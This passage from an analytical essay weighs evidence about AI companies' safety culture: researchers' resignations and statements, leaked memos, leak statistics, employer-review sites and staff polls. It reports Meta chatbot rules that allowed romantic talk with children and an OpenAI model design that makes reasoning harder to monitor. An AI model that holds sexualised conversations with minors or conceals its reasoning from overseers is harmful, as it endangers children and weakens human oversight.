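Coxon also conceded, by Axios' account, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would later have to "cut corners". A critic with an audience of 100 million had good reason to mention any example he knew of, so the concession is some evidence that nothing blatant had happened where he could see it. But a pretraining researcher who had been there a few months would see little of how the company tests a finished model or decides to release it. The concession also narrows his fourth claim. Applied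 to Anthropic, "not acting responsibly" has to mean joining the race at all, since he knew of no particular safeguard that the company had dropped.

### The replies from Anthropic and OpenAI

Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe received the most support. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Marks also said companies keep building because of commercial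 pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, which is close to Coxon's second claim. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called the account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

Hubinger, Marks and Benton are first-hand witnesses to their own beliefs, and Coxon's motives have no bearing on what they said. Their statements are weaker evidence about Anthropic's staff in general, because all three work on safety, probably talk to one another, and were responding to a post they had just read. Hubinger's estimate also covers ten years, while Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, so Hubinger did not quite endorse the date. The claim was already believable before they responded. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe.

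Hubinger was more favourable to his employer on the fourth claim, that neither company is acting responsibly. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best".

Coxon's charge that OpenAI's staff don't grasp the stakes has the least support, even though he had worked there far longer. paddo quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calling for "extreme caution", and mentions two OpenAI safety employees who said the labs should slow down. These replies support Coxon's general alarm but count slightly against this charge. Coxon had left OpenAI for a competitor, which might have influenced his opinion of it, although he then criticised the competitor as well.

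On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for a slowdown. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. paddo argues that the two agreed only about the danger. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon was more positive, calling the essay "a substantial step towards what I was talking about" in an interview reported in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026).

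Amodei had his own reasons to side with a popular critic. Anthropic was reportedly hoping to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that Nolan says could approach $2 trillion, and a public fight over human extinction could have hurt the listing. His agreement makes it less likely that Coxon misdescribed how Anthropic's leaders think. It provides little evidence about whether the company acts responsibly, because a chief executive might have said the same thing either way.

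### The dispute over Coxon's publicity

Coxon had arranged at least some coverage in advance. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his posts went up. Arranging coverage is normal for someone with a message to spread, but it fits poorly with his statement to ABC News that he "wasn't actually hoping for any big response".

On 24 September the online publication Pirate Wires, citing unnamed sources, alleged that DEY., a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. One source, whom Pirate Wires described as having direct knowledge, said the firm had also booked Nate Soares, a prominent safety advocate, for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon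 became a media superstar*, copied the Pirate Wires post to a web forum.

The denial and the charge could both be true if Coxon hired the firm after he spoke, and emails or an invoice would show when its work began. If he misled people, readers should be more careful about anything that rests on his word alone, such as his account of his equity or of what executives say in private. Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's agreement would not be affected, because both men gave them publicly under their own names.

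Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who is himself trying to build artificial general intelligence. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he accepts that Coxon's fears seem "heartfelt", but says that Coxon belonged to an organised movement worried about AI before he joined either company. If that is right, Coxon probably didn't learn at work that AI might kill everyone, and his forecast adds little to what the movement was already predicting. It would also make him more likely to read his own fears into his colleagues' remarks, though he could still report accurately what they said.

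### Founders of rivals, dismissed staff and campaigners

People who leave to start a competing lab have the most obvious commercial interest. Amodei has said that he left OpenAI because he no longer trusted its leaders to be sincere. The Decoder reports his complaint that people at the top decided matters such as governance, safety studies and how to release models, even though he had led the GPT-3 project. His account does badly on the four questions. Giving it doesn't hurt him, since his company, Anthropic, benefits if customers and recruits distrust OpenAI, and he gave it years after he left. Outsiders also can't check whether OpenAI's leaders were sincere. His testimony about who made which decisions is more useful, because emails and minutes could confirm it.

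His competing interest may also result from his belief. Someone who thought OpenAI's leaders were untrustworthy, and that the technology was coming anyway, might start another company. An opportunist might do the same, so founding a rival doesn't distinguish an honest critic from an opportunist.

Dates help more in judging whether a competing interest explains a criticism. Ilya Sutskever wrote his criticisms of Sam Altman in 2023 and founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Mira Murati said in 2023 that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading the way to AGI, and she founded Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Since neither company existed when its founder criticised Altman, a wish to promote it is a poor explanation. This timing doesn't rule out motives from inside OpenAI. Murati briefly became chief executive when the board removed Altman, for example, so a sceptic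 could point to ambition.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He also said he had earlier written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and that the company had reprimanded him for sending it to the board. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure. Anger about the dismissal can't explain a memo he wrote before it, so the memo would be good evidence that he was sincerely worried about security. Grievance is much more likely to have shaped his explanation of why he was fired, and OpenAI's interest in defending the decision may have shaped its own. The same difficulty arises with the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

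Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund based on his expectations for AI. That gives him a financial reason both to promote his forecast of rapid progress and to get it right. Neither reason has much to do with whether OpenAI's security was weak in 2023.

Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk than Coxon. When he refused OpenAI's exit agreement, he expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI changed its policy in May 2024, which allowed him to keep them. The change doesn't weaken his refusal as evidence of sincerity, because he expected the loss when he refused. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts about advanced AI, and his reputation and funding depend partly on people taking those forecasts seriously. His refusal is therefore stronger evidence that his criticism in 2024 was sincere than that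 his current predictions are accurate.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, as Lichtenberg recounts. He wrote at the time that Google had "acted very responsibly". This was the clearest concession to a former employer by any of the former employees discussed here, and it makes a grudge against Google an implausible explanation for his warnings. His account is also of limited use as evidence on lab culture, because he was warning about the technology rather than accusing the company.

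### The interests of people who stay

Employees who defend their lab usually have more money at stake than the people who criticise it. Most of a long-serving employee's wealth may be in the company's shares, which they may not yet be able to sell. They also have a career, friends on the same team and a decision to work there that they want to justify. Someone who has spent five years at a lab because they believe careful people should build AI first has a strong reason to keep thinking the lab is careful.

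Some evidence from other industries suggests that equity keeps employees quiet. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies gave ordinary employees more stock options in the years when they were misreporting their finances. Among those companies, the ones that granted more options were more likely to escape whistleblowing allegations. The paper suggests that managers use options to discourage employees from speaking. AI companies compete for scarce researchers, which is an innocent reason to pay in equity, so generous grants don't imply that they have anything to hide. But the shares can discourage criticism even if nobody intended them to.

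This makes the replies from Hubinger and Marks more valuable than ordinary praise or criticism. Both work for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, and both said that nobody there knew how to make its most ambitious product safe. They were admitting that the company has no plan, which investors and regulators could quote against it. The theory that talk of danger is advertising, which implies that the statements helped Anthropic, explains this admission less well than it explains a vague remark about how powerful AI will be.

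Safety researchers also have an interest in the matter, because fear of AI brings their teams money, computing power and influence. They may sincerely overrate a danger they think about all day, and most people who thought it small would have chosen other work. So Hubinger's 10% is good evidence of what a senior safety researcher at Anthropic believes, but much weaker evidence of the actual probability. These biases have less effect on his statement that the company has no plan, which Anthropic could disprove by publishing one.

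## Leaked documents and what patterns of leaking show

A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of internal information, usually to a journalist and usually by someone who stays anonymous. When the leak is a document, readers depend much less on the leaker's memory or honesty. A memo preserves its wording and usually its date, author and recipients, the kind of details John Dean got wrong about his meetings with Nixon.

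### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who built and trained the company's products (Dawn, *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, 2025). The rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children, and the sample answers marked acceptable included one admiring the body of an eight-year-old. The rules also set limits, such as a ban on describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

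Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. If the only evidence had been a former employee's memory of such a rule, the company could have called that memory mistaken. Meta removed the examples after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies." The company declined to release the revised version, so outsiders could not read it to check the correction.

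A genuine document may still be a draft that nobody adopted, but this one listed its approvers, who included Meta's chief ethicist and legal, public policy and engineering staff. Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, told Hendrix (2025) in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* that it was an operational document that the company was using to train its model. He also explained that staff would not adjust the model because of an answer the document called "acceptable", even if the answer wasn't ideal. Willison (2025) found it frustrating that companies keep documents like this confidential, because they are some of the best descriptions of how a system can be expected to behave.

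The rulebook included no reasons for the passage on children. Its approvers may have failed in their review by reading the passage and accepting it, which would suggest bad priorities, or by signing off on 200 pages without reading them closely, which would suggest haste.

Emails that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit filled in some of the missing history in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* reports that, according to the filing, Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions after safety staff had warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* gives a more mixed picture, in which he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls. Stone replied that the state's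 account was inaccurate and relied on selective information, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*.

It is fair to object that an opponent selected the documents, though Meta could answer by publishing the rest. The objection matters more for claims about the rules as a whole than for claims about a single rule. One approved passage proves that Meta's rules allowed romantic talk with children, whatever the other pages contain, but it doesn't prove that the rules were lax in general, because a reporter looking for the worst examples in 200 pages will find some.

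### Dario Amodei's messages to staff

In July 2025 WIRED obtained a Slack message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he admitted this would "enrich dictators" and called it "a real downside". He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the plan an "ethical reversal". The message is strong evidence that Amodei saw the conflict with his principles and discussed it openly with his staff. It can't show whether anyone at Anthropic argued against the investment, or whether an objection could have stopped it.

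A second message, a memo by Amodei, did Anthropic more damage. The company had refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of its models because it wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would remove Anthropic from federal systems, and within hours OpenAI had a Pentagon deal. Amodei then sent the 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater*. The technology publication The Information printed it in full on 4 March.

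Amodei called OpenAI's deal "safety theater", its staff "gullible" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies". According to the summary in The Information's *Anthropic CEO Memo* (2026), he also wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not given Trump "dictator-style praise". NDTV's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Slams Sam Altman For 'Straight-Up Lies' In Pentagon Deal* also reports his claim that OpenAI cared about placating its employees while Anthropic cared about preventing abuses.

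The leak proves that Amodei wrote this, but not that he was right about OpenAI's motives. He was inferring them from outside, as the head of a competitor. According to *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026), critics pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position. His doubts about the deal have better support, since OpenAI later admitted that it had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and added restrictions.

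On 5 March Amodei confirmed and apologised for the memo in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He regretted its tone, said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and called it out of date, but he didn't identify any claim in it as false. He also denied that Anthropic had leaked it or asked anyone else to. Both texts are imperfect evidence of what he thought, because he wrote the memo in anger on a chaotic day and the apology in a week when he was trying to placate the government. The memo is probably the better guide to how he spoke to staff, and the apology to what he was prepared to defend.

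Some internal texts are less candid. The same week, an internal memo from Altman about renegotiating the Pentagon deal appeared on social media (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Altman released it deliberately, so it is evidence of what OpenAI wanted the public to read, much like a press release.

### The report on OpenAI's Astra model

On 1 September 2026 The Information reported security concerns about OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model. The company had changed the model's design in a way that could make part of its reasoning harder for people to monitor. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*).

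Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm. They said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning readable, and Pachocki promised more details. Their reply confirmed the central fact but disputed its importance, which outsiders couldn't judge without tests of the model. Three days after the report, Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that some safety experts still wanted to know how the model was achieving its results.

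The design is also only indirect evidence of culture, since a careful company might have adopted it after long internal argument and extensive testing, or a careless one to save money. Minutes or messages showing who objected and how managers responded would help distinguish these cases.

### Leaking as a form of voice

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman proposed that members of a declining organisation can respond in two main ways, by leaving (*exit*) or by complaining to try to change things (*voice*). *Loyalty*, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and more willing to complain first. When leaving is easy, voice tends to weaken, because the people who care most about quality may leave instead of arguing.

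Well-known AI researchers can easily leave their employers. In July 2026 alone, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Some people also speak out as they leave. CNN (2026) describes a former head of safeguards research at Anthropic who left warning that "the world is in peril", and a departing OpenAI researcher who warned that the technology could manipulate users.

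Leaking lets employees complain outside the company without leaving or giving their names. On one view, people do this when internal channels have failed them. The political scientist Stephen Hess, quoted in Adweek's *Why Do Leakers Leak?*, described the whistleblower's leak as a possible last resort for frustrated officials who can't correct a wrong through regular channels. Brian Martin's *Don't Blow the Whistle!* (2025) argues that going openly to the authorities is usually disastrous for whistleblowers and their cause, and that legal protection usually fails, which makes leaking a serious alternative. *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing* adds that technology companies control information about themselves so tightly that leaks have become a crucial source for lawmakers and the public.

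The best evidence, which comes from the American government, suggests that most leaking is not voice of this kind, in which people expose something they think is wrong but lack the power to fix. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) concludes that the vast majority of people who leak classified information have no interest in reporting wrongdoing, and that leaders leak far more than their subordinates do. In a survey from the mid-1980s, 42% of current and former senior officials said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak to the press. Their most common reasons were to correct false information, draw attention to a policy and win outside support for it.

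Senior officials know more secrets, meet more reporters and gain more from good coverage than junior ones. The same is true of executives, directors and investors at an AI company, although nobody has surveyed them about leaking. Labs also recruit people who think their work could endanger the world, which may make leaks motivated by conscience more common there than in a government department.

*Why Talk to Journalists*, an online post by a reporter, lists the reasons the reporter thinks sources talk, including attention for their own work, trading gossip, hurting competitors, feeling some power over a boss, something like therapy, status, and a sense of obligation. A commenter objected that the post called sources' behaviour perplexing but then gave an obvious explanation, obligation. The commenter wrote that most people care more about ideals and other people than about power or status.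 The reporter replied that journalists tend to be cynical and agreed that some sources have altruistic motives.

Neither the reporter nor the commenter can say how common each motive is. The reporter has dealt with real sources but has to guess their motives, and a few habitual gossips may account for many of the calls. The commenter was describing people in general, but leakers may be a small and unusual minority. Motives also overlap, since an engineer who is alarmed by a launch may also dislike the manager who approved it.

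When a leaked document is genuine, the leaker's motive mostly affects what was left out. Someone in a factional fight can leak a rival's rash email and withhold the apology that followed. The reporter's post also gives an example of how much influence a source can have over an article. CNN had covered a suicide involving ChatGPT, and a remark from one anonymous former OpenAI employee about an intense race between companies connected the story to AI safety more broadly. The reporter offered this example to encourage potential sources, but it should also make readers cautious about the wider interpretation in such an article, which may come from one person with a cause.

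Companies also leak information themselves. Pozen distinguishes leaks from "plants", which leaders authorise, and coins the word "pleaks" for the large grey area between them. A document that a news outlet says it "obtained" didn't necessarily come from a disloyal employee. Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) presented Amodei's apology as a scoop and said that Axios had obtained a copy, but the apology was a blog post that Anthropic itself published. Reporters also piece stories together from public records and many small conversations, and the results can look like leaks.

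### What a rise in leaks means

The number of people who could have leaked a document matters a great deal. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of passing it to a reporter, the probability that it gets out is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose *p* is 1 in 1,000 at a contented company and 3 in 1,000 at a discontented one.

| Recipients | Chance of a leak, contented company | Chance of a leak, discontented company | Likelihood ratio for "discontented" |
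|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 5.8% | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 99.8% | 1.15 |

With these invented numbers, a leaked message to 2,000 people is almost no evidence of discontent, because it would probably have leaked anyway. The same reasoning applies to Amodei's Pentagon memo, since Albergotti (2026) thought it was bound to get out (*Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*). A leak from a group of 20 people is better evidence that something is wrong, though the cause may be a quarrel among executives rather than unhappiness among the staff.

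Growth therefore produces leaks by itself. Albergotti recounts that Amodei used to think aloud on Slack and trust employees to keep his remarks confidential, and that he continued to do so as Anthropic became a huge company whose chief executive's every word could make news. OpenAI's roughly 3,000 employees also discussed their work constantly on Slack, according to former staff cited by Palazzolo, in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*. More leaks from either company could mean more discontent, more staff, more press interest or weaker security, and each explanation predicts something different:

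| Explanation | What should also be true |
|---|---|
| More discontent | Leaks per employee rise, more of them concern complaints that staff had already made internally, and internal polls get worse |
| More staff | The total rises but leaks per employee do not |
| More press interest | Leaks rise at several labs at once, and many of them are trivial |
| Weaker security | The extra leaks come mostly from files that many people could open, and they fall when the company restricts access |
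| More leaking by leaders | Leaks favour one executive or faction, or appear shortly before an announcement |

Companies know who could open a leaked file and how many complaints came before the leak, but they rarely publish this information. Even counting leaks is hard. Pozen describes a study that classed 2.3% of front-page stories in two American newspapers between 1949 and 1969 as relying mainly on leaks. The study counted a story only if later evidence, such as memoirs or officials' recollections, showed that it had come from a leak. National security reporters told Pozen that any systematic attempt to identify such stories would fail. Counting headlines would be worse, because one memo can produce dozens of articles.

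### How companies try to stop leaks

Technology companies were fighting leaks before the current AI boom. In 2021 Apple investigated Janneke Parrish, a program manager, after someone gave the press details of a staff meeting and a memo that warned against leaking. Parrish denied any involvement, but Apple confiscated her phone and other devices, according to NPR's *Tech workers recount the cost of speaking out* (2021). The radio version by Allyn adds that Facebook had locked down internal message boards and that Netflix had dismissed an employee it accused of leaking documents. According to Axios' *Tech's leaky world* (2021), such efforts rarely work.

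AI has made it easier to search for suspected leakers. OpenAI's security team reportedly gives news articles to a special version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The system finds files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* credits the story to The Information, which cited one person familiar with the matter, and notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the method has caught anyone.

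Access records show only who could have leaked something. They are of little use when 2,000 people received a document, but when only 20 did, each of them is an obvious suspect. Monitoring therefore most deters leaks from small groups, which reveal the most about a company. It may also make honest staff more careful about what they write. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, and in 2026 it fired three members of its safety team over their handling of information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three, who deny leaking the Astra concerns, published a letter saying that current employees are now afraid to speak up. They have an interest in saying so, but a dismissal can frighten colleagues whatever the reason for it.

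Leaking also affects later evidence. Reporters may paraphrase a document if quoting it could expose a source, and readers then can't check the wording. Executives who expect leaks may write blander messages and settle sensitive matters by phone. Albergotti suggests that Amodei may come out of the Pentagon dispute more calculating. Anthropic's later messages could then look more moderate even if nobody's opinions had changed. A fall in leaks at any lab could reflect either better morale or more fear.

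Companies can also give people less reason to leak. OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish its policy on internal whistleblowing, and in late 2025 Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was about to become the second. If leaking is partly a substitute for internal complaints, an internal channel that staff trust should reduce leaks about safety but have little effect on gossip or leaks by executives. The public would then have less evidence about the company, even if it handled every complaint well.

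### The case against leaking

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, criticised the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024, arguing that disclosing confidential information from frontier labs can be dangerous even when the leaker means well. A technical detail that reveals a safety problem might also help a rival copy a risky method or a spy steal a model. The leaker usually can't tell who will use the information, and can't take it back. When thousands of people know a secret, the decision to publish falls to whoever is least worried about the consequences, even if all the others think it too dangerous.

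Leaks can also damage safety work inside a company. Product managers who expect a safety researcher to go to the press may stop inviting that researcher to meetings, so the company misses objections it might have acted on. Transformer describes executives' fear that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

Amodei's Pentagon memo shows that a leak can do harm without exposing wrongdoing. Albergotti cites people familiar with the matter who said the memo infuriated the administration and encouraged it to carry out its threat to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Employees and outsiders already knew from Amodei's public protest what he thought of the dispute, so the leak revealed little except how angry he was.

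The argument is much weaker against the leak of Meta's chatbot rules. The rules didn't explain how to build or steal a model, and Meta removed the passages about children only after Reuters asked about them. The day after the story appeared, Senator Josh Hawley ordered the company to preserve its records and hand over documents to Congress (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). The Astra report is a harder case because the technical information that let outside experts question OpenAI's choice could also interest competitors. Kahn reports that several of those experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

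## Anonymous workplace sites, internal polls and staff letters

Testimony and leaks come from a few people, and it is hard to know how many of their colleagues agree. Review sites, staff polls and open letters offer numbers, but how well these reflect opinion inside a lab depends on who stayed silent and what they would have risked by speaking.

### How Blind and Glassdoor check who is writing

Blind is an anonymous forum and review site popular with tech workers. New users register with a work email address to confirm where they work. Blind says it keeps this check completely separate from their accounts, so it can't even recover a forgotten password. Harvard's *Blind* leaves open how well the company lives up to that claim, but notes that people have trusted the site enough to expose wrongdoing at Uber and Korean Air. Requiring a work address may also help employers keep staff off the site.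 Business Insider reported that Tesla employees complained the company was trying to block the app.

Glassdoor publishes reviews of employers by current and former staff, mainly for job seekers. A reviewer needs a working email address or social media account and may post one review per company per year. Moderators look at each review before it appears, but they do not investigate whether its claims are true. The company also says it cannot fully confirm who a reviewer is or whether they worked at the employer, so an outsider could review an AI lab.

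Some employers have also tried to raise their ratings by pressing employees to write positive reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation quoted in Ask The Headhunter (2019), a careers newsletter. Glassdoor forbids this and sometimes posts a public warning on an offending company's page.

Reviewers can't count on staying anonymous. A federal court in California ordered Glassdoor to identify people who had called the toymaker Zuru a "burn out factory", according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. Glassdoor's terms warn that an employer may guess the author from the review's content, the location and the department's size.

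### What the ratings of AI companies show

By June 2026, OpenAI had 4.1 out of 5 stars from 101 reviews, and 74% of reviewers would recommend it, according to Glassdoor's *OpenAI Reviews*. Glassdoor's *Anthropic reviews* showed 4.2 stars in May from only 27 reviews, with 86% recommending the company. If these ratings are simple averages, one more one-star review would lower Anthropic's to about 4.1, the same as OpenAI's.

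Glassdoor gives newer reviews more weight, so one recent reviewer can affect a company's rating more than in a simple average. Glassdoor's *OpenAI reviews* put the share recommending the company at 72% when there were 100 reviews and 74% when there were 101. One extra favourable review would raise a simple percentage by less than half a point.

The written comments are mostly about working conditions. A reviewer in March 2026 praised OpenAI's pay but complained of stress and bad work-life balance. Among the reviews shown with Glassdoor's *The most well-run startup I've seen in my career* (2024), one Anthropic employee warned that it was hard to get by on 40 hours a week. Another called the company the best place for safety research and said of the poor work-life balance, "hey this is what we want". A one-star review from May 2026 accused Anthropic's managers of routine temper tantrums. That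 complaint is serious, but it doesn't show whether the managers listen when a tester wants to delay a launch.

Blind's users also rate OpenAI well. It ranks near the top of some 220 companies, with its smallest advantage in work-life balance.

Pay and workload are the main topics on these sites at other companies too. Chaudhary, Malhotra and colleagues collected 767,224 posts and 63,477 company reviews from Blind for *Blind Leading the Blind* (2023). "Total compensation" was by far the most common two-word phrase in the posts, appearing in about a quarter of them, and work-life balance came up most in the reviews. Every employee has a salary and working hours, and jobseekers want to compare them. Far fewer employees see a dispute over a safety test, and those who do must usually keep it confidential. Blind's review form also has separate ratings for career growth, management, culture, work-life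 balance and pay, but none for safety.

The topics people write about most are not the ones that best predict their overall rating. Chaudhary and colleagues found that overall ratings correlated much more strongly with scores for culture (0.71) and management (0.70) than with scores for work-life balance (0.49). Some trading firms known for long hours had the highest overall ratings. But culture on these sites mostly means how pleasant and well run a workplace is, so a good rating on Blind doesn't show that a company is careful about risk. A company whose staff like and trust one another can still take too many risks, perhaps more easily because nobody wants to object.

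### Who writes reviews, and what they leave out

People with strong opinions are more likely to review their employer. In *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, Marinescu, Klein and colleagues tested this using Glassdoor's "give-to-get" policy, which requires visitors who have read a few items to contribute one before reading more. In a sample of 188,623 American reviews from 2013 to 2016, they compared reviews written immediately after this prompt with the rest, which they treated as voluntary. After adjusting for differences between reviewers and employers, they found that voluntary reviews were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five.

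These extremes largely cancelled out, leaving the voluntary average only 0.035 stars higher. Even so, some industries ranked in a different order in the two sets of reviews. Consulting ranked above advertising and marketing in the prompted reviews but below it in the voluntary ones. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is small enough that their order could change in the same way.

Prompted reviews aren't a random sample either, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 639 American workers recruited online. Some could choose whether to review their main employer, while the others had to do so to get paid. Nobody in the second group dropped out, so their reviews are a fair guide to what everyone thought. The voluntary reviews were more negative. Offering a bonus worth 75% of the basic payment, or asking people to think about how a review would help others, brought in more reviews and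 reduced the bias.

So voluntary reviews were slightly too favourable by one comparison and too harsh by the other. This may be because the people Glassdoor prompts are often looking for a new job and may be less happy than their colleagues. Because the two comparisons disagree, readers can't correct a lab's rating by adding or subtracting a standard amount. Two of the four researchers worked for Glassdoor, according to Chicago Booth's *Love It or Hate It?*, and the company benefits from evidence that its prompts make reviews more balanced. This conflict of interest is less of a concern for the experiment, because it assigned people at random and did not use Glassdoor's site.

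Fear of retaliation affects what critics are willing to reveal. In *What's the Inside Scoop?*, Sockin and Sojourner (2020) examined 6.6 million Glassdoor reviews to see when people hid their job title or location. Reviewers who disguised their title, for instance by entering "anonymous", gave 0.38 stars less than others, controlling for employer and date. Those who left it blank gave 0.04 stars less. The pattern also held among reviews by the same person, so it isn't just that people who write negative reviews are more private.

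Reviewers hid more when the risk was greater, as we would expect if fear is the reason. In one- and two-star reviews, current employees were 3.2 percentage points more likely than former ones to leave out their title and 4.1 points more likely to leave out their location. People at smaller firms, where an author is easier to identify, also hid these details more often. But Sockin and Sojourner could study only posted reviews, so they could not count the critics who were too afraid to write anything. They cite a survey of public-sector workers in which only 27% of those who had been mistreated complained, and 66% of those who complained reported retaliation.

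Even at an AI lab with thousands of employees, the team that tests a model for one kind of danger may have only ten people. A member who posted a review describing how managers treated the team's findings would be easy to identify, even without a job title. Vague criticism, such as "leadership only cares about shipping", is safer to post but harder to check. The absence of detailed safety complaints on Glassdoor is therefore weak evidence that staff have none.

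### Polls and the people who do not answer

Everyone gets the same question in a staff poll, so it can reach people who would never write a review. An employer that runs the poll also decides which results to release. It might report that 90% of staff are proud to work there, but not that 40% are afraid to raise a concern.

Outside groups can also survey staff. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI company employees, developed a survey of insiders with Coventry University to learn how companies manage risk and how staff raise concerns. The university's ethics board approved the questions. AIWI uses the answers for its own strategy and for research on the field, and does not rank companies. It points out that staff therefore can't help or hurt their employer by how they answer, which should make the answers more honest. But without rankings,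 the survey won't show whether OpenAI's staff are more worried than Anthropic's. People who respond to a whistleblowers' organisation are probably already more concerned than their colleagues. And if anyone who comes across a survey can take it, nobody can calculate a response rate.

The response rate matters more than readers may expect. Suppose a lab asks all 1,000 of its staff whether managers take safety objections seriously. Of these, 300 answer, and 180 of them (60%) agree. If none of the 700 others agree, the true figure is 180 in 1,000, or 18%. If all of them do, it is 880 in 1,000, or 88%. With a response rate *r* and a share *p* of respondents agreeing, true agreement lies between

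*r × p* and *r × p + (1 − r)*

The gap between these limits is always the share who didn't answer.

| Response rate | Agreement among respondents | Lowest possible true agreement | Highest possible true agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 18% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 76% |
| 90% | 60% | 54% | 64% |

If 60% of respondents agree, more than 83% of staff must have responded to guarantee that a majority of all staff agree. The usual margin of error for 300 people chosen at random from 1,000 would be about 5 points either way, but it applies only if those who answered are like those who didn't.

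The extremes are unlikely, and knowing something about the staff who didn't respond can narrow the range. If between 40% and 80% of them would have agreed, the true figure is between 46% and 74%. That assumption needs evidence, such as a follow-up survey of people who ignored the first one. The limits are useless for Glassdoor, because even if all 101 of OpenAI's reviewers still worked there, they would be about 1% of its staff. The share of employees who would recommend the company could be anything from under 1% to over 99%.

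### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

An open letter records only the people who agree with it, usually by name. The number of signatures is a minimum for how many people were willing to endorse the text, but those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid, been indifferent or never seen it. A signature is better evidence of conviction when signing is risky, and may be very weak evidence when refusing to sign is risky.

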